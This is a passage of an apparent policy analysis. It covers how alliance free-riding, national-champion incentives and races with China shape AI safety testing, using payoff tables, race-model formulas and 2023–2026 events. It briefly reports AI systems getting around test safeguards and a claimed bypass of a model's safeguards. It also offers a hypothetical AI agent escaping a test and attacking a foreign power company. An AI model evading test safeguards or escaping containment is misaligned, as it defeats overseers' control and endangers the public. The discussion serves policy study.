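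The member refuses only because both incentives are present. If no work moved to an ally, the tests would cost the member 2 and bring it 4, so it would go ahead with them despite the incentive to free-ride. If it bore the whole loss itself, the tests would bring it 20, and it would accept losing the work.

The outcome is no better if every member faces the same choice. Suppose each member's tests prevent a separate loss of 20, and a member that skips testing while all the others test takes 4 in share from them. The table shows what one member gains or loses compared with a bloc where nobody tests.

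| | This member tests | This member does not test |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other four test | −2 | 0 |
| All of the other four test | 18 | 20 |

Each government's payoff is 2 higher if it skips the safety tests, whatever the others do. But if they all skip the tests, each gets 0, when each could have had 18 if all had run them.

The other members could pay the careful one to test. Together they gain 20 when it does, so paying it 3 would leave every member better off. Olson and Zeckhauser propose a similar remedy, in which members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share its benefit. With AI, the allies would first have to agree on how much danger the tests remove, which governments find hard to measure even in their own labs.

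The United States is the obvious candidate to act alone because it has the largest economy to protect, but its labs also have the most business to lose. If the work at stake for the member bearing half the loss were worth 12 instead of 4, the tests would cost that member 14 and it would decline too. In June 2026, the US government had no mandatory safety requirements for developers and was relying on their voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

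The example also assumes that each member's tests add to safety whatever the others do. That fits a world in which each lab carries a small, separate risk. If a single careless lab is almost certain to cause a disaster, the five members might prevent a loss of 100 only if all of them test. A member then gets 18 by testing when the other four do and only 4 by not testing, so it tests. But a member that tests alone loses 6 and protects nobody. The main problem is then whether members trust each other to test, as in the race experiment with human players.

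### When a government gains from its own caution

Armies often serve national purposes as well as shared ones. Portugal raised its forces in Angola for its own purposes, though they may have strengthened NATO a little. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude that such private benefits bring an alliance closer to the level of defence it needs. They also suggest that allies who grow suspicious of each other may contribute more, because each keeps extra forces in case the others turn on it. Economists now treat defence that yields both shared and private benefits as a "joint product". *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (1993) surveys this model alongside the original one.

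Competition for a share of a joint project affects AI safety testing in the opposite way to army size. A larger army strengthens the government that builds it, but a longer test sets its lab back in the competition. A government that distrusts its allies therefore has a reason to test less.

Still, a government can benefit from its own caution, as Britain seems to have done. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May, Britain's technology department, DSIT, announced an agreement with Australia in *UK and Australia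 pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026).

A country that does not own the leading labs can gain influence by being good at testing them. This gives Britain a reason to pay for safety research that its allies will share. The Mythos case is weaker evidence that Britain would hold back a company of its own, since Mythos is an American model. The British government also wants successful domestic companies. In October the Chancellor announced a package intended both to "scale up home grown AI firms" and to keep the country safe from threats (HM Treasury, 2026).

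### Rules that tie work to location

An international programme can resolve competition among members for work by fixing each member's share in advance. The European Space Agency (ESA) does this through geographic return, a rule in its convention that companies in each member state should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what that state pays in. ESA divides a country's percentage of the contracts by its percentage of the contributions, and the ideal result is 1. Contracts for more technologically interesting work get a higher weight in this calculation.

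Suppose a country pays 20% of a €1 billion programme and its companies have so far won €140 million of work, which leaves them €60 million short. When a final contract worth €60 million comes up, ESA has a strong reason to pick a bidder from that country, even if a company elsewhere would do the job better. Companies expect this, so a lead contractor may choose partners by nationality before considering their skill. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended phasing out the rule in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Its defenders argue that governments pay more into ESA because the money returns to their own industries, as Olson and Zeckhauser's account of private benefits would predict.

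A joint AI project with fixed shares could be safer or more dangerous than one without them. In the worked example, the careful member loses 4 because work moves to an ally. If its share were fixed, it would lose only 2 by running the tests, and it would run them.

But a fixed share protects careless labs as well. If a country is due a tenth of the project's safety testing, and the only company there that can do it is poor at finding dangerous behaviour, the project might have to hire that company anyway. Splitting the work among more countries could also leave gaps. For instance, one lab might train a model and another add its safeguards, with each assuming that the other has checked how the two interact.

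The American AI Exports Program rewards location more loosely. It offers other countries complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, assembled by groups of companies. In principle, at least 51% of the value of the hardware must be American, and the models must come from companies that Americans own and control. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can exempt a "national champion enterprise" from these limits, but only in its home country. If American companies supplied most of the rest, Mistral, for example, could be the main supplier of models in a package for France but not in one for Brazil.

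Washington presents the initiative as help for its partners. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, it is meant to build up their domestic industries by connecting their leading AI companies to American technology. It also keeps those companies in a supporting role elsewhere, where they might otherwise compete with American labs.

The programme does not appear to have lowered any safety rule. Its conditions concern ownership, origin and links to China. Each package must also include cybersecurity measures, but none of the conditions that GPPi describes rewards a lab for testing its models more thoroughly. GPPi also notes that the department has no clear criteria for granting exemptions. A government that wants an exemption for its champion may therefore hesitate to adopt rules that Washington dislikes. This could plausibly weaken standards, but no government is known to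 have held back for this reason.

### France, Germany and the rules of 2023

The clearest case of governments defending their own labs came at the end of negotiations over the EU's AI Act in 2023. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

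Two young companies with an interest in the outcome, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying models. Mistral had started in France that spring, with Cédric O, the country's former digital minister, as an adviser. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced a funding round worth about $500 million that November, with investors that included Bosch and SAP.

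The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December agreement kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, but reserved the strictest ones for models that might pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that probably no European model had reached at the time. Developers of models above it have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that publish their models openly, as Mistral did, got less paperwork if their models stayed below the threshold.

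Protecting national champions was very likely an important reason for the resistance. A few days after the agreement, Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. He said that France was neck and neck with Britain in AI and that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models. He was comparing France with an ally, although he added that both were far behind the United States and China.

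This was an attempt to block a proposed rule, so it was not strictly corner-cutting. It also would have helped more companies than Mistral and Aleph Alpha, because the AI Act covers any company that sells in the EU, and OpenAI and Google would have escaped the same duties. A general exemption benefits a national champion only if the rules would have hurt it more than its rivals. That may well have been true, since a legal and testing bill of €2 million is trivial for Google but serious for a company with a few dozen employees. But that difference is a better argument for helping smaller companies with those costs than for dropping the tests.

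### The EU's delay in 2026

The EU later postponed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

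The delay weakened a safety commitment for at least a year, and national champions had asked for one. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, called for a two-year pause in applying the EU's AI Act. But the Commission also had a practical reason, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and enforcing rules that companies don't yet know how to follow does little for safety. The Atlantic Council sees the proposal as part of a wider shift, in which governments that had been writing AI rules turned to AI to revive sluggish economies.

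The delay is also a poor example of governments loosening rules for frontier labs, because it mostly helps companies that use AI in hiring, lending and manufacturing. The duties for general-purpose models are separate, so a lab that fails to check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon gains nothing from the delay.

### American control over allies' access

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut its allies off from the strongest models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as Hendrix reports in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses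 in critical systems. The order made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan or the United Kingdom, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

The official reason was security. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could get past Mythos's safeguards, as Newsbomb reports in *Η κυβέρνηση Τραμπ απαγορεύει την πρόσβαση αλλοδαπών στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη της Anthropic*. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to suspend the release. Anthropic thought the weakness too narrow to justify a recall, and a source familiar with the matter said Fable had passed the government's own tests before its release, according to Demir's (2026) *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*.

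The government's order tightened restrictions on a domestic lab and hurt one of the country's strongest AI companies, so protecting a national champion does not explain it. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist".

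The allies asked for their access back. At the G7 summit that month, von der Leyen argued that sharing the best models safely was in both sides' interest, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The leaders also discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic resumed its plan to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

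Military deterrence protects even allies that don't pay for it, but the United States can give an AI model to one ally and refuse it to another. This gives Washington bargaining power that Olson and Zeckhauser thought the largest member of an alliance usually lacks. It could use that power to demand that its partners tighten security, or that they drop rules American labs dislike. GPPi suggests that Washington might make access conditional on buying American technology, or offer concessions on other issues in return for such purchases.

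So far the EU has publicly refused to trade its rules for access. In July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU wanted to use Mythos but that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls so that they would all apply similar standards.

### How lost access strengthens the case for champions

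The restrictions may have changed allies' incentives more than their rules. A government that expects to lose access to American models has more reason to protect a lab of its own. In the worked example, the value for lost share rises above 4, because a country whose lab falls behind may have no other source of models.

Uppsala University (2026) argues that medium-sized economies can either adopt foreign AI systems and accept that another state may cut them off, or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind permanently. It suggests that they pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. If they did, the partners would compete with each other for shares of the project.

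Others may look to China. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer them at the margin over American frontier models. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. An American restriction meant to improve security could therefore push some allied users towards systems with weaker protection.

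At the December summit in Paris that launched the Mistral and ASML computing project, European leaders asked for easier finance, more public purchasing of European technology and simpler regulation, according to Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI*. Early in 2026 the Atlantic Council had still considered it "more a risk than a reality" that governments would use their contracts to favour local AI companies over American ones. "Simpler regulation" could mean less paperwork or shorter safety tests, but the leaders have not yet proposed weakening the tests.

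The European Commission is working on a technology fund that could take stakes in AI companies, as Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reports. The Commission also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so if the fund bought part of Mistral, the officials overseeing the company's safety would work for an institution that wanted its investment to succeed.

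### Governments that asked for more testing

Many allied governments called for stricter rules in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September Alexander Stubb, president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around test safeguards. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call.

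The signatories want developers to test every frontier model before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and report serious incidents to each other. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

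The call is not binding and does not specify what level of capability should trigger action. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories that Hindustan Times (2026) listed. Most of the governments that signed have no frontier lab. In the worked example, a member without a lab gains 4 and loses nothing when an ally tests, so it would naturally support a rule that applies to others.

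The Canadian and German signatures mean more because both governments now support mandatory tests that could one day delay a domestic company. Canada is home to Cohere, which develops AI models, and Germany resisted binding rules for such developers three years earlier. But neither country has a lab near the frontier of AI development, so they are probably giving up less than Washington would.

On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security. They will work on compatible standards, share information about frontier risks, including through intelligence channels, and hold regular exchanges about how to evaluate models. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The partnership spreads some of the effort of safety testing, because each country's institute can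 use tests the other designs. It does not require either country to restrain its labs, so neither risks losing work to the other.

The commitments made in Paris on 9 November go further because companies also signed them. Developers promised to publish their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers and that participants agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public database.

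Policymakers made one promise that bears directly on free-riding, which was to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. If a country or its labs had to pay for damage abroad, the member in the worked example would weigh the whole loss of 20 against its cost of 6, and it would test. So far, policymakers have promised only to clarify the law. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties for any of the commitments, according to Libnanews (2026).

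Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part but are not on the list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

Mistral also signed, so a government with a national champion endorsed outside testing and the company accepted it. This suggests that governments don't always shield their own companies. Macron's position had changed greatly since 2023. He told *Les Echos* that France would promote European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to follow, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He was speaking mostly about protecting children, but he described the effort as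 the start of regulation for frontier AI.

Mistral would also benefit if the Americans followed, because it would lose little from extra testing that its rivals also had to do. Three weeks later Macron told European companies that they could win the AI race. The two positions are compatible if he wants strict rules that bind everyone, but they would conflict if France had to apply such rules first, which the Paris commitments have not yet required.

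The EU's AI Act is a harder test of member governments' intentions because it carries penalties. As adopted in 2024, it allows the Commission from August 2026 to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, order developers to reduce serious risks and, if necessary, take a model off the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

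Because the Commission enforces these duties across the whole EU, France cannot draw business away from Germany by quietly enforcing them less strictly against Mistral. It would have to persuade the Commission to be less strict, or get the law changed for everyone, as it tried to in 2023. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, head of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued in September that Europe could already hold the leading labs to account by consistently enforcing its existing laws. He warned that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and that the companies could carry on as before in the meantime.

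## Does a shared adversary reduce or increase the pressure in theory?

A shared adversary gives allies a reason to stop quarreling, since each would rather lose to an ally than to the adversary. It also gives them a reason to hurry. Economic models of conflict suggest that allies often quarrel less when they face an outside rival. But they may put the effort they save into racing the adversary, which does not improve safety. Whether safety improves on balance depends mainly on how much friendlier the allies become and how close behind the adversary is.

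### Why allies might compete less

An ally's success is easier to accept when an enemy would otherwise succeed. A British lab may hate losing customers to an American one, but mind it less if a Chinese company would otherwise set the terms for both. Race models represent this as lower enmity between the two allies.

Governments may also argue less about their share of a project if a quarrel could delay it, and they may accept discipline they would normally resent. For example, a government that guards its independence might let American inspectors check how its labs protect their model weights if it fears that China will steal them.

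*Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster 2004, published in *Economic Theory* in 2007) models the quarrel over shares. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of time and can spend it on producing something useful, winning a larger share for the group, or winning a larger share within the group. One example is the EU, where countries compete for subsidies while interests inside each country compete for that country's portion.

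Suppose there are two blocs with three members each. Let A be the intensity of the contest inside each bloc, and B the intensity of the contest between the blocs. A contest is more intense when more of the output is up for grabs, or when small differences in effort matter more. If output is proportional to productive work, Münster's formulas imply that members divide their time between the internal contest, the external contest and production in the ratio

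4A : B : 1

| Intensity inside each bloc (A) | Intensity between blocs (B) | Time on internal contest | Time on external contest | Time on production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

When the contest between the blocs intensifies, members spend less time fighting each other. Social scientists call this the group cohesion effect. In Münster's model, it happens because members get more out of fighting outsiders than they did before, so it doesn't require loyalty or a strong leader.

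But members also produce less. Safety research that benefits everyone is closest to productive work in this model, so it would probably shrink along with the infighting. The last row of the table shows that calmer relations inside the blocs also leave more time for the contest between blocs. A bloc that fixed its members' shares in advance might therefore race harder against its adversary, though it would also have more time for production.

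The cohesion effect depends on members having limited resources. Münster also examines a contest for a prize of fixed size, in which members can spend as much as they like. In that case, the intensity of the outside contest doesn't affect how much members spend on fighting each other. This may better describe labs bidding for a $200 million contract, since a lab that can raise billions can afford to compete at home and abroad at once. Skilled researchers and computing power are harder to get at short notice than money, so real labs probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

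Gaining a new adversary can also have a different effect from a more intense rivalry with an existing one. When A is 0.5, three allies with no adversary spend half their time on their internal contest. If a second bloc of three appears and B is 0.5, that rises to 57%. All six now draw on the same pool of output, so each gets a smaller part of what it produces and has less reason to produce it. A common pool might describe labs that sell in one world market, but it doesn't fit allied governments dividing contracts for their own joint project.

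### When a bloc directs its rivalry outward

*War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2011) reaches a stronger result by changing the order of decisions. Each group first decides collectively how much every member must put into fighting outsiders. Members then individually divide what they have left between production and fighting each other. In equilibrium, groups always commit enough to the external conflict to prevent any internal fighting.

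To see why, suppose a group expects its members to waste some of their remaining resources on quarrels. It can take those resources and use them against the other group, winning a larger share without reducing production. It keeps doing this until its members have nothing left to waste.

The other group does the same, so neither gains. Suppose again that there are two blocs of three, with output proportional to work and a moderately intense internal contest (0.5 on Münster and Staal's scale). Their formulas imply that half of all resources go into fighting outsiders, if the external contest is not too intense. Without any external conflict, members would have spent the same half on fighting each other. Spending on the external fight rises as allies distrust each other more over shares, and reaches three quarters of resources if the internal contest is twice as intense.

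This result is unwelcome for AI safety because labs in an AI race are most tempted to skip precautions when competing against external rivals. A government could stop its labs from fighting over domestic contracts by enlisting them all in a national effort to beat China, but the labs might then test their models less.

Münster and Staal assume that a group can force its members to contribute, which Pax Silica cannot do. They find that the outcome is the same without this power as long as fighting takes up no more than about 80% of resources. But if shares are very insecure and the group cannot enforce its decisions, internal fighting returns. In an earlier version of *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, members choose everything at once, and conflict is usually either entirely internal or entirely external.

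### Why caution may suffer

An adversary can make caution look disloyal. Suppose a Canadian minister asks for three more months to test a model that a joint project has just finished. Her allies can accuse her of giving China three months, whereas without an adversary the argument would be about whether the tests are worth the money.

American officials already describe speed as protection. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said that US labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, a delay for testing weakens that defence, and officials must weigh this against the danger the tests might reveal. But officials who treat the lead as the main safeguard may stop asking whether the labs' own models are safe.

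A leading state may also become less willing to punish an ally. The political scientist Glenn Snyder explained the underlying problem in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Each member of an alliance fears abandonment, in which its ally leaves or fails to help, and entrapment, in which an ally drags it into a conflict it doesn't want. Supporting an ally firmly makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely. It also reduces the supporter's bargaining power, because an ally that is sure of support has less reason to make concessions.

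A state might be caught up in an AI accident that an ally's careless lab caused. Suppose the lab's carelessness does the leading state an expected harm of 5, and the leader would lose 3 by suspending the ally from joint work. The threat of suspension is credible, so the ally tightens its rules. If an adversary then catches up, the ally's engineers and chip factories may become much more valuable. Once the leader would lose 8 by suspending the ally, the ally can ignore the threat.

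But the adversary also makes the ally more dependent on the leader, which gives the leader more leverage over it. In Snyder's account, the side that needs the other less has more bargaining power. Washington could probably discipline a small member that relies on American models and military protection, but it would have more trouble with the Netherlands, whose chip-making equipment it needs. Disciplining allies would also not restrain the leading labs, which are American.

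### A race with an ally and an adversary

The basic race model can show how these effects combine. With one rival, the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, where D is its lead and e is the rival's enmity. With several rivals, the leader must give each of them a reason to hold back. Each rival therefore puts its own cap on the leader's safety, and the lowest cap is the one that counts:

leader's safety = the smallest D/e among all the rivals, or 1 if that is lower

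This extension is an unpublished illustration. It keeps Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, except that enmity can differ between rivals. Rivals with higher caps don't change the outcome, because they already do better by letting the leader win.

Suppose an American lab leads an allied lab by 0.1, and the ally's enmity is 0.5. The American lab chooses safety of 0.2. Then a Chinese lab with enmity of 1 enters the race, which may lower the ally's enmity to 0.2.

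| Situation | Cap set by the ally | Cap set by the adversary | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.2 | None | 0.2 |
| Adversary 0.3 behind, ally friendlier | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adversary 0.1 behind, ally friendlier | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adversary 0.3 behind, ally no friendlier | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Safety improves here only if the adversary is more than 0.2 behind and the ally's enmity falls. The fall in enmity is necessary because an extra rival by itself can only add another cap on safety.

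A bigger lead over China also helps only until it reaches 0.5, because beyond that the ally sets the limit. Measures that widen the lead could backfire if they anger the ally. For example, export controls that cost allied companies a lot of business might raise the ally's enmity from 0.2 back to 0.4, which would lower its cap to 0.25.

Sharing technology could cancel the benefit of friendship too. If the American lab helps its ally catch up until the lead is 0.04, an enmity of 0.2 gives a cap of 0.2, the same as before the adversary arrived. Allies that pool their research need to reduce their enmity faster than the lead shrinks, or else stop competing to finish first.

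The formula includes only how much the followers would lose if the leader won. If an American lab leads, Chinese fear of an American victory therefore lowers that lab's safety, but American fear of China has no direct effect on it in this version. This is because the model assumes that the highest score always wins. If luck also affects who wins, the leader's own fear affects its safety too, and an ally might speed up because two allied labs have a better chance of beating the adversary than one.

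### When a trailing state takes the risk

In that illustration, more distance from the adversary never makes the leader less safe. It can make the leader less safe in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a state that is behind, very hostile and fairly capable deploys a risky technology early instead of waiting to understand it better.

The payoffs show why enmity matters so much. Winning costs a state nothing, losing costs it e, and a disaster costs both states 1. If two level states both wait, each expects to lose half the time, at an average cost of e/2. Suppose one of them considers deploying a limited version early. Let w be the chance that this ends the race, through either victory or disaster, and d the chance of a disaster. Deploying early then pays if

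w × e/2 > d

With w at 12.5% and d at 1%, not waiting is worthwhile only if enmity is above 0.16. Two close allies might therefore both wait, while two enemies with enmity of 0.6 would not.

A trailing state understands the technology less well, so it runs a bigger risk to achieve the same result. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each attempt by the trailing state has an 11% chance of disaster, compared with 1% for a more knowledgeable state using an equally powerful version. A very hostile state may accept that risk because it expects to lose if it waits. The leading state may then take more risks to end the race before the other state causes a disaster.

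Stafford, Trager and Dafoe think that Britain would probably not trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, but that Russia might. If the bloc's export controls leave China a little behind and very resentful, they could therefore be worse for safety than controls that put it out of the race, or even than letting it catch up. But catching up raises the risk if the trailing state would otherwise wait.

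They also extend the model to three states. When enmity and the technology's early effectiveness are both moderate, the safest arrangement can be two states tied for the lead and one behind. That resembles a bloc with two strong members and a weaker adversary, but the result isn't specific to allies.

Countries outside the main rivalry could in principle reduce the danger by helping the trailing state catch up, or by helping the leader get far enough ahead that the trailing state gives up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against treating this as general advice. They suggest that reducing hostility, or persuading both sides not to deploy, may work better.

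### Should democracies seek a lead?

Amodei made the best-known case for an allied lead in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly and limit its adversaries' access to the resources they need to build it. The coalition would use its advantage to achieve military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported it.

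Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk campaign group, replied that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the contest a suicide race, because developers are closer to building AI that outperforms people at most tasks than to knowing how to control it. He wanted the United States and China each to set binding safety standards for their own companies, as governments do for medicines. Companies could then build useful tools but not systems they couldn't control. Each government would set its standards for its own protection, so neither would have to trust the other.

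The main disagreement is whether more time is enough to make AI safe. In the race models, a lab with a long enough lead can always make its AI safe. If Tegmark is right that nobody knows how, a lead of a few months helps very little, because a lab could spend all of it on testing and still have no solution. Amodei's strategy works only if the research succeeds before the lead runs out.

Tegmark's alternative depends on both governments believing that the danger is very high. If they think a disaster is only fairly likely, each may still prefer to race when it expects the other to. In the researchers' game with human players, the risk had to be above about 92% before SAFE was the better choice whatever the rival did. Below that, trust still matters. Few officials in Washington or Beijing seem to believe the risk is near that high.

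By September 2026 Amodei was arguing that the industry should slow down, but he still tied the amount of slowing to democracies' lead over autocracies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that democracies should keep this lead "as large as possible" to give themselves room. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead. Similarly, Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

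If both sides otherwise move at the same speed, a six-month lead over China allows six months of delay in total. A lab could delay three models by two months each, but its lead would then be gone. The allies would also have to agree on who slows down. If only Anthropic waited, OpenAI would overtake it long before a Chinese lab did.

Allies may also fail to use a larger lead to slow down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of Western efforts to build AGI (AI that can do most things people can). Combining computing power might speed up development and increase the lead over China, so the project could slow down later. But if governments had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead.

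Forethought, a research organisation, adds that China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the model's weights, which could wipe out the gain. It says teams inside a merged project might also race each other. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and is very uncertain about the overall effect, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one project.

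Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, offers some evidence for Forethought's political worry. People in Washington told Qian that tighter controls on China would make the United States more comfortable about slowing down. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Tests over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian thinks they often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, or assume one impressive example is typical. If so, "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not slowing down. Conversations on one trip are weak evidence, but this objection is hard to answer without saying how large a lead would be enough. A government that intended to use its lead for safety could say in advance how many months it would need and what its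 labs would do with them.

Amodei's argument therefore works best if the lead is large, the allies have agreed on how to use it, and the research can succeed in the time available. The allies currently have no such agreement. A coalition that pursues the lead before working on the agreement and the research may end up with Tegmark's race and few of the benefits Amodei hoped for.

### Where talks with China stand

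Reducing hostility between the bloc and its adversary would help in all of these race models. In the basic model, halving a rival's enmity helps as much as doubling the lead over it. Tighter restrictions on China might widen the lead but also raise China's enmity, which would undo some of the gain.

Forming the bloc may itself have worsened relations with China. When ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said Beijing opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reported.

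In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments said the next exchange would take place no later than November, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to people briefed on the preparations. Officials were relying largely on direct contact between senior figures. The channel is meant to prevent an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a national security crisis. For example, if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. This would limit the damage, but it would not give either country's labs more time for testing.

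Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi also called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

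None of this has slowed the race. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

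Chinese advisers have also rejected slowing down. After Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said at a forum in Hong Kong that development mattered above all. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

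These are advisers' opinions, and Beijing may not adopt them. Still, they are more compatible with a shared safety standard than with a joint slowdown. If China required the same tests as the allies, a government inside the bloc could ask its labs to run them without facing accusations of helping China.

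## What do experiments show about groups that face a common rival?

In experiments, people usually give more to their own group when it competes with another. This supports the idea that allies who face a shared adversary will quarrel less over contracts and shares. But in most of these experiments, giving to the group helps it win, whereas a safety test may slow a bloc down. In simulation games about AI, which are more relevant here, American companies usually sided with the US government against China, yet no team held back its most powerful system over safety concerns.

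### Two teams of three

Much of this research uses the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma, a game the psychologist Gary Bornstein introduced in 1992. In *Experimentvorstellung*, Dengler and Mahl describe a study of 90 male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef published in 1994. In each game, two teams of three played against each other. Each student received 5 shekels and either kept them or contributed them for his team. If both teams had the same number of contributors, every player got 9 shekels. For each extra contributor on one team, its members each got 3 shekels more and their opponents each got 3 less.

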